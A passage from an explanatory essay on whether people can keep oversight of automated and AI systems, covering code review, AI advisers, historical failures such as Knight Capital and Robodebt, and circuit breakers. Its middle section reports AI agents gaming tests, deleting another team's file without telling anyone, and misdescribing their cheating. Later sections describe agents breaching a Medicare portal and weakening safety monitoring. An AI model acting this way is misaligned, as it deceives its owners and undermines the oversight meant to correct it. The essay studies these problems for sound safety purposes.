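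The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that automated reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while people continued to approve about half without comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, and handled most of the extra load by approving about twice as many changes without comment.

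People did more reviewing in total than before. If the number of changes tripled while the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with a human comment rose by roughly 60%. But the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because their share grew from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

The share of changes that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or perhaps many human reviews never caught much.

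Reverts are a poor test of whether people notice errors, though, because developers revert a change only after somebody has noticed a problem with it. If hidden defects increased and people got worse at spotting them, the revert rate could stay flat. The revert rate also leaves out faults that take years to matter, such as working code that nobody can safely modify. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and poor maintainability. The study had no comparison group in which people kept reviewing everything, and the company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other firms may differ.

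The cause looks more like overload than automation bias. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Reviewers had too much code of every kind to read; they were not approving AI-written code because they trusted it. This is mildly encouraging, because a firm can fix overload by hiring reviewers or slowing down, whereas warning people about automation bias does not reliably cure it.

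Other studies of code review mostly point the same way. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79% of the merged changes that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers with little responsibility for the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller difference. People reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The difference disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few very prolific contributors probably caused it. However, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by about half from early 2024, for both AI-written and other changes.

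Automated reviewers do not necessarily reduce human reviewers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines open-source projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Human contributors submitted more changes at first, and bots submitted more and larger changes.

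### Whether AI advisers would warn people

If people cannot read everything, AI systems might read it for them and raise the alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He assumed that developers can align an AI system with an individual person at little extra cost. On that assumption, his reasoning goes roughly as follows:

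1. The people who run or own organisations want to keep their own power.
2. Before they accept a new way of running things, at least some of them will ask an AI adviser where it leads.
3. An aligned adviser will tell them if it expects them to lose control.
4. They will then choose something else, using the votes and legal powers they still have.

Greenblatt's argument does not require people to be public-spirited or to coordinate. He also did not expect people to approve every decision. AI systems could run whole companies, as long as the people entitled to change the arrangement asked for advice about it at some point. He thought some people might deceive others to gain power, but doubted that very powerful people would all be fooled by their own organisations before asking anyone for advice. If some organisations did go wrong, the rest of society could take them to court. He called the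 argument less than airtight and considered power grabs by humans a real danger.

According to this argument, an AI adviser could make up for many of the limits of human attention. It does not get bored, and it could review every decision instead of 1% of them. The owner would need to ask only one good question, such as "Will I still be able to change this in ten years?"

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, saw the appeal of Greenblatt's view, since people do not want terrible outcomes and would ask how to avoid them. But he also suspected something like a law of conservation of wisdom, under which an AI system that serves the preferences of unwise people will not create wisdom that was not there before. Someone may prefer not to disrupt things, or not to think too hard about a subject, and an adviser that goes along with this is doing what its user wants. The user may end up miserable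 even if the adviser was loyal, because what people want today often conflicts with what they want for later.

Suppose a retired investor asks an adviser to keep her portfolio growing and not to bother her with governance. The adviser could obey for twenty years while her shares lost all practical influence, or it could interrupt her against her instructions because it judged that she would care if she thought about it. Byrnes considered the possibility that developers would build the second kind of adviser, which gives more weight to what people would endorse on reflection. The wisdom would then come from the developers, and the adviser would be changing its users' minds by design. He worried that this gives up some of the control the adviser was meant to protect, and that developers would have to get it right the first time. The high ratings that the chatbot users gave to conversations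 that put their own judgment at risk are a small piece of evidence for his pessimism.

Kulveit objected to the word "we" in the claim that we would ask for advice. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister already serves their institution at least as much as they direct it, mostly without noticing. Leaders get status and money from the institution, and in return they do what keeps it strong. They may never ask for advice, or may be unable to act on it.

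Kulveit also asked what the adviser would be allowed to say. He imagined one that politely confirms the country is heading for disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then declines to advise on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal, and offers some mental health tips. The example is a joke, but the constraint is realistic. Kulveit doubted that today's AI systems are aligned with individual users, or that anyone seriously aims for that. Developers decide what their systems may discuss, and a company that installs an adviser for its managers will have its own views on how freely the adviser should criticise the company.

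Another participant in the discussion thought that advisers might be bad at predicting the slow decline of an institution, because developers build the abilities that customers pay for and this may not be one of them. An honest adviser could then give false reassurance. Its mistakes would also be hard to detect, because a forecast about who will hold power in thirty years can't be checked until then.

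It may not matter very much if most people ignore good advice. One commenter reasoned that if only 1% of people listened to their advisers, human influence might fall a hundredfold but would then hold steady, because that 1% would know how to protect their share. This supports Greenblatt's claim that humanity as a whole would keep some control, though with power extremely concentrated.

### Harm without an obviously bad decision

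Greenblatt and Fabien Roger expect people to step in once the results are obviously bad. Raymond Douglas, replying to Roger, doubted that this standard is strict enough. He thought that developers could probably prevent gross lying, but that much of the harm from unethical business and mass manipulation comes from ruthless optimisation, including the selective use of technically true facts, rather than from lies. An AI system that writes advertisements could test thousands of accurate sentences and keep the ones that make people buy things they later regret.

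Douglas expected most of the economic damage to come from the combined effect of many firms' choices. A chief executive who notices that the company does something harmful to stay competitive may shut down the department responsible, but the harm continues if every rival keeps doing the same harmful thing. He wrote that politicians already leave systems in place that produce terrible conditions for citizens, partly because their own incentives are poor.

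Suppose AI-run suppliers are slightly cheaper than human-run ones, so each year every firm in an economy moves 1% of its remaining spending on human-run suppliers to AI-run ones. Human-run suppliers would keep 61% of their original share of this spending after 50 years and 37% after 100 years. An auditor could inspect every purchase and find no error, because each one was right by the buyer's own standards. The value of $d$ in the sampling formula would be zero even for a perfectly alert reviewer.

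This example also partly answers Douglas's objection, because a change of that size would be easy to see in national statistics. Governments already publish figures on wages, employment and company ownership, and journalists and economists argue about them. People could well notice the trend decades before it was complete. They would find it much harder to agree that it was bad, since in any given year the goods would be cheaper and nobody would have done anything wrong. The objection therefore seems weaker as a claim about what people can see than about what would make them act.

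### How honest current AI agents are

AI advisers and monitors help only if they report truthfully, and Roger's argument depends on the same condition. Researchers now test for a closely related problem called reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, adds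 figures for Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's models.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The lowest rates support Roger, who claimed only that developers could prevent gross dishonesty if they wanted to. OpenAI appears to have nearly prevented it on these tasks. But an owner who picks a model for its price or speed could easily end up with one that cheats in half of such situations. The scenarios probably contain more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does, so the rates are more useful for choosing between models than for predicting how often an office agent will misbehave.

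Rare cheating is also harder to notice. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a month and a reviewer checks 1% of them, with a 50% chance of recognising a cheat. Within the first month, the reviewer would almost certainly catch an agent that cheats in 62.8% of tasks. If the agent cheats in only 0.8%, the reviewer would need nearly five years to have a 90% chance of catching it once. The agent that cheats less would do far less damage in the meantime, unless it cheated on the tasks that mattered most.

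Tests suggest that an owner should not rely on an AI agent's own account of its work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a series of cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each did 475 runs and cheated in between 7.8% and 14.1% of them, for instance by searching the web for answers or getting around the limits of the test environment. When the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had cheated, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. These models were older than the best ones in Gray Swan's tracker and took different tests, so comparing the two sets of figures does not show how fast honesty is improving.

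Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did.

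Catching the cheat helped less than one would hope, since 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This clustering makes cheating easier to discover, because a sample is more likely to include some of it. But an owner who corrects only the case they find may leave many copies behind. It would probably be safer to remove the cheat from the shared record as well.

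Tests like these cover only behaviour that somebody thought to test. Anthropic tries to make a broader case in its *Risk Report* (2026), which argues, among other things, that its models are very unlikely to have undiscovered, severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour. The report lists several ways this could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem.

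In October, METR staff examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities are still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training work well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Limited capabilities will provide less reassurance as models improve, and the argument that humans keep control depends on those more capable models being honest.

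METR had less evidence to work from than a financial auditor would. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the only one its customers have, led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

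## Stepping in: how long correction takes and what it costs

After the first sign that an automated system is making bad decisions, somebody still has to work out roughly what is wrong, get a decision from whoever has the authority to stop it, and carry that decision out. The system goes on doing damage in the meantime. If it loses $r$ dollars a minute, and people take $t_1$ minutes to notice, $t_2$ to decide and $t_3$ to act, the damage by the time it stops is

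$$r\,(t_1+t_2+t_3)$$

Repairing the damage comes afterwards and can take far longer.

Official inquiries and court cases have established most of the correction times for four automated systems that moved money, two in American financial markets and two in government benefit offices. All four followed fixed rules, and none was AI in today's sense. They are therefore better evidence about the people around an AI agent, who will be much the same, than about the agent itself.

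### Minutes: Knight Capital and the flash crash

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, malfunctioned as the market opened. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, according to the US market regulator's order against the firm, the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had not retested Power Peg after a 2005 change that moved the counter used to stop it once an order was complete. A signal meant for the new code activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million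 trades in about 45 minutes.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in an account for unmatched trades, but the account collected trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

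Knight's staff first tried to step in without success, and one attempt made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off Power Peg on those servers too. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute of trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) describes the firm as close to bankruptcy.

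A working limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, so at the average pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on leftover test data, but it fixed only that system and didn't ask whether others could fail in a similar way.

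The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was over even faster. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, traced its start to an investment firm that used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

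At 2:45:28 p.m., software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused futures trading for five seconds under a rule set in advance. Buyers returned and the futures recovered, but many individual shares kept falling for several minutes, a few of them to one cent. After the close, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 level and let trades below that cutoff stand.

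Some human intervention probably deepened the crash. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) mentions that many firms' trading programs shut down until senior staff had reviewed and reset them. This was prudent for each firm, but together the shutdowns removed many of the buyers needed to support falling share prices.

Stopping the fall in futures on 6 May 2010 took five seconds, but explaining it took months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists preliminary findings from 18 May and fuller ones from 30 September. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the fall.

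### Years: Robodebt and MiDAS

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. It compared the income people had reported with their annual tax records. Those records did not show when in the year the money was earned, so the system spread it evenly. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half with no income. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight on benefits and demand money back.

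Government lawyers questioned the legality of Robodebt's income averaging in late 2014, before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme investigated how officials set such concerns aside before Cabinet adopted the scheme as a budget measure. A pilot started in April 2015. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, dates heavy public criticism to the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

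Community Legal Centres Australia refers to several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt. The government did not appeal, so no higher court had to rule on the method, and the system kept sending other people demands based on it.

The government admitted that Robodebt was unlawful in November 2019, after Deanna Amato's test case in the Federal Court led it to do so, The Conversation reports. Amato had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, much like the claimant in the example. By the time of the admission, the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business.

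Redress has taken longer than the scheme lasted. In November 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million it had collected and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants appealed against their settlement. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of about A$3,800 each.

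Michigan's unemployment agency had a similar failure with MiDAS, a $47 million system that began deciding fraud cases by itself in October 2013. MiDAS looked for mismatches between claimants' and employers' reports. It then put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people before the agency stopped automatic decisions in August 2015.

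Many accounts cite a 93% error rate, but they apply it to different sets of cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applies it to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applies it only to findings that no person had reviewed. This fits the state's figures better, because the state's first review covered only about 22,000 fully automatic findings. Robert Charette's later tally in IEEE Spectrum (2018) gives an error rate of 85% for about 40,000 automatic findings and 44% for about 22,600 that involved staff. If the two groups of cases were comparable, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but almost half of the accusations involving staff were still wrong.

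Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found appeals upheld only 8% of the fraud findings, and that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so many could not appeal in time. Meanwhile the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, which would have made MiDAS look like a great success to a manager who looked only at that figure.

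In October 2022 the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement for people whose property the state had seized without due process. It excluded anyone whose money the state had first taken before a cut-off date (Michigan Public, 2022). The court gave final approval 15 months after the announcement, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*. By then, the automatic decisions had been over for more than eight years.

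### Who could stop each system

| | Knight Capital | Flash crash | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | 6 May 2010, 2:32 p.m. | April 2015 (pilot) | October 2013 |
| First warning | 8:01 a.m., unread emails | About 2:41 p.m., steep fall in futures | Late 2014, legal advice | By April 2015, a federal lawsuit |
| Stop | About 10:15 a.m. | 2:45:28 p.m. for futures; about 3:00 p.m. for most shares | November 2019 | August 2015 |
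| Sum | Over $460 million lost | $4.1 billion sell order | A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts | Over $66 million growth in the penalty fund, not all of it wrongful |
| Who noticed | The firm's own staff | Traders and exchange software | Recipients, lawyers, academics, tribunals | Claimants and their lawyers |
| Who could stop it | The firm | Exchanges | Ministers and courts | The agency and courts |
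| Redress | None for the firm, which also paid a $12 million penalty | Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades that day | Refunds from 2020, further settlement in June 2026 | Refunds, then $20 million with final approval in January 2024 |

Knight lost money more than ten thousand times as fast as Robodebt raised debts, yet Robodebt's total was larger. The speed of correction seems to have depended mostly on who was losing money. Every minute of delay cost Knight's staff and shareholders money, and they had the power to disconnect the router. Robodebt and MiDAS brought in money for the governments that ran them, and took it from people who had little money for lawyers and often did not know why they owed anything. Ending Robodebt also meant giving up savings the government had planned for.

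The market errors were also easier to spot, because everyone could see immediately that a share price of one cent was wrong. A false debt arrives in a private letter, so the recipient cannot tell whether 400,000 other people have received one like it.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, classify scenarios of lost control over AI by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. Robodebt was very hard to interrupt in practice, though switching it off took no technical skill. In the two benefit cases, the owner resisted stopping the system, whereas most discussion of stopping AI systems concerns whether the system itself would resist.

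This comparison rests on four cases, all famous because they went badly wrong. Failures that nobody noticed are not on record, and their absence makes correction look faster than it is. Suppose half of all failures come to light after one year and half after twenty. A researcher who studied every known failure that began in the past ten years would see only the first half, and would conclude that correction takes a year. Small mistakes that people fix within the hour are also missing, because nobody holds an inquiry into them, and their absence makes correction look slower. The record can therefore show that long delays happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

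### An AI tool for cutting contracts

In March 2025, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a tool that used a language model to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He had the first version ready on his second day on the job. ProPublica obtained the code and published an investigation in June.

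The tool sent roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract to a general-purpose model to assess whether the work was essential to veterans' care. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. The model wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department replied that its staff had reviewed the decisions, and the engineer told reporters that he would never recommend simply running his code and doing what it said. Staff may well have reviewed them, because two dozen cancellations out of 2,000 suggests that people rejected most of the tool's advice or had not yet got to it. But the department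 had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and Democrats in Congress could not find out which ones. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which cancellations began with a misreading, and suppliers or patients who lost something have little basis for an appeal.

### Stops designed in advance

The five-second pause in the flash crash was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far too fast. People decide beforehand what triggers a halt and how long it lasts, which reduces $t_2$ and $t_3$ to almost nothing when a crash comes. Spending caps on AI agents work in much the same way, as does Claude Code's rule of going back to the user after three blocked actions in a row.

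A circuit breaker can stop a failure before anyone knows its cause. A limit on Knight's account would have stopped the orders even though nobody knew what Power Peg was doing. But a circuit breaker needs a trigger that fits the failure. US exchanges had used market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, but the flash crash did not trigger them. The Dow Jones index fell a little over 9% at its worst, just short of the 10% trigger, and under the rules at the time, a 10% fall after 2:30 p.m. would not have halted trading anyway.

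Exchanges and regulators responded in June 2010 with trading pauses for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for at least five more. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee liked the idea but found that one mistaken trade could trigger a pause, and that buyers who came back after a few seconds then had to wait. It recommended first limiting trades to a price band, with a full pause only if buyers or sellers stayed away. The committee was also unsure that a five-second pause would be enough in a crash that followed real bad news, since only other algorithms can respond that quickly.

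Under the current market-wide rules, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 March the halt came after one second of trading. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from large trading firms, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The halts were not meant to stop prices from falling, and on three of the four days the index closed lower than it had been when trading stopped.

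China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt at a 5% move and a closure for the day at 7%. The market triggered both twice within four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. Once the first halt ended, a further fall of only two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day, so investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. The first two American triggers are six points apart, so prices can fall further after the first halt before trading stops again. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how the Chinese halts affected prices and traders' behaviour.

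Economists call this rush to sell the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market approaches a trigger, making a halt more likely, and they report supporting data. In an article from MIT Sloan, Chen also asked whether the American market needed to stop so often during a real economic shock. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found the opposite of a magnet effect in March 2020, with traders tending to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile just after reopening, but that buyers came back for the worst-hit shares and the halts helped on balance. With only four American halts, all within ten days, the evidence supports well-spaced triggers more than it supports any particular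 number.

Benefit offices could use similar rules. For example, an agency could be required to suspend automatic fraud findings if people won at least seven of the first ten appeals. If 92% of appeals succeeded, as in Michigan, the rule would trigger about 99 times in 100. In a sound system where 20% of appeals succeeded, it would trigger by mistake less than once in 1,000. Such a rule might have stopped MiDAS after ten decided appeals, long before it reached 40,000 people. But the rule depends on people being able to appeal, and Michigan's poor notices would have delayed its use. An agency could avoid that problem by having staff re-examine a random sample of findings each month.

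An owner also has to install an automatic stop and leave it on. In November 2010, partly because of events like the flash crash, the SEC required brokers to have automatic limits that block erroneous orders. Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls satisfied the rule, but never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A government that expects to make money from an automated system has even less reason to add a rule that might switch it off.

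### When the owner learns last

A company that runs an AI agent may know about a failure well before the people it affects do. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

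For about three months, the government could not investigate the breach or consider whether to tell patients. Even a response within a day would have made little difference to the total delay. If the effects had been serious, those months would have mattered far more than any weakness in the government's emergency plans.

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. ABC News reported in October that some OpenAI agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, which could delay the discovery of other problems. OpenAI deserves credit for making these cases public, and other developers may have similar ones that they have not found or not disclosed.

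### Why decisions get harder to take back

Stopping a system returns its work to people, who must be able to do it. When a firm first automates its purchasing, its former buyers still work there and can take over immediately. If a fifth of them leave each year and the firm replaces none, about half remain after three years and a tenth after ten. New staff then have few experienced colleagues to learn from. Suppose returning to human buyers would cost $50,000 in the first year and $2 million in the tenth. If a fault in the AI agent would waste $300,000, the firm would save money by switching back in the first year but lose money by doing so in the tenth.

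Michigan laid off many of its unemployment agency's staff when it brought in MiDAS, so it had fewer people to take over the cases or re-examine old ones. Records also disappear. MiDAS searched back six years, to claims from as early as 2007, and Robodebt reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. People who no longer had their old payslips could not easily prove the computer wrong. Knight had lost knowledge of its older code. Its staff removed the wrong code because they did not know how a function from 2003 would react to a signal from 2012.

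Skills can fade even in people who keep their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The researchers suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out suspicious spots.

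That is a large drop in a short time, but the study cannot show that AI caused it, because it was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never had the software. The centres did 74% more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since AI has usually raised detection in randomised trials, this suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The study also does not show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

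Older evidence from aviation suggests that the ability to understand a situation is more at risk than manual skill. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand flying was mostly still good, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. A person who takes over from an AI agent will mostly need to understand the situation well enough to know what to do.

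People may also never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin, in a study published by Anthropic in January 2026, had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others, and were not significantly faster. Some of those who used it to ask for explanations did well. The experiment covered one short task, so it doesn't show what years of such work would do. But it suggests a loss that would be harder to reverse than the Polish doctors', because experienced doctors can relearn a skill they once had, while a firm that has trained no novices for ten years would have nobody from that decade who had ever learned it.

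Firms can slow this down by having staff do some of the work unaided, much as pilots practise in simulators. The practice adds to the cost of oversight every month and helps only when the automation fails, so it is easy to cut.

### Whether events could become too fast

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* extends the worry from single systems to society. AI may bring very rapid change in technology and how people live. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change leaves them less control. If events became fast enough, human choices would have almost no influence on them, and the result would probably be bad for humans. AI Impacts compares this to a car's stopping distance, which includes the distance the car travels before the driver touches the brake.

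Knight's collapse fits the argument well. The company was losing $10 million a minute, so its staff had no time to think, and they guessed wrong when they acted. The argument can also be made without assuming that individual decisions are quick. If new AI systems, weapons or kinds of company appear every few months, a law that takes three years to pass will deal with problems from several generations ago.

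One reply is that AI can speed up human participation too. An AI system could read 97 ignored emails in a moment and show an engineer which server to disconnect. It could summarise thousands of complaints about false debts for a minister, or draft a law in an afternoon. AI Impacts lists faster detection and response among the counterarguments, and doubts whether deliberate steering has ever mattered much for civilisation's survival.

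AI can help people correct problems faster, but it cannot speed up every part of a human decision equally. Suppose a correction takes 100 hours, of which people spend 90 finding the fault and working out a remedy, and ten discussing whether to adopt it. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, the whole correction takes 10.9 hours, about nine times faster than before. If AI has also made events 100 times faster, people are further behind than they were. They could also cut the ten hours of discussion by accepting whatever the AI system recommends, but then they would no longer really be participating in the decision.

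Circuit breakers offer a way around this, since people can spend their ten hours, or ten months, deciding when to halt a system before anything has gone wrong. They work for dangers with a measurable symptom, such as a position of $6 billion where there should be $2 million at most. They help much less with a gradual loss of influence, because people do not agree on what to measure, let alone what level should trigger a halt.

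Speed also explains only part of the record. Robodebt ran for more than four years, which gave the officials in charge ample time to read the legal advice, tribunal decisions and news coverage. A faster system would not have made them more willing to stop, and it would have issued more false debts while they waited.

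## Competition: whether those who keep a human check fall behind

To be able to stop a bad system in time, an owner has to employ staff, accept delays and practise, and rivals may choose not to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage against companies that cede substantial control to AI systems, and may become unable to compete. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that waits for a person to approve each decision loses some of that benefit.

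Other pressures also push firms to replace people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers have to pay people minimum wages and meet safety standards, and they face few such costs for AI systems. Firms and workers may also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over, so people get worse at it before AI is ready to replace them.

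*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that owners who insist on staying involved in decisions will lose to those who don't, because an owner will achieve more by giving an AI system a goal and leaving it free to gather resources. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that human ownership and competition among AI systems would provide checks and balances. The essay responds that spreading AI systems widely makes the problem worse, because every owner then faces the same pressure to give up control. It also doubts that a legal duty to have people approve decisions would help much, since approvers who know that they cannot improve on the AI system's choices, and that they are the main cause of delay, will probably learn not to object.

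In the 2025 forum exchange on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one commenter compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A spends half on one human worker and half on five AI workers, while company B spends everything on ten AI workers. If the human does as much as one AI worker, A gets six units of work and B gets ten. Investors will prefer B, which can cut its prices until A goes bankrupt.

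The example is persuasive about jobs but shows little about control, because B has shareholders too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three things that usually go together: the labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour and the parents supply the values. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but that this alone does not make human values uncompetitive.

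### The two teams

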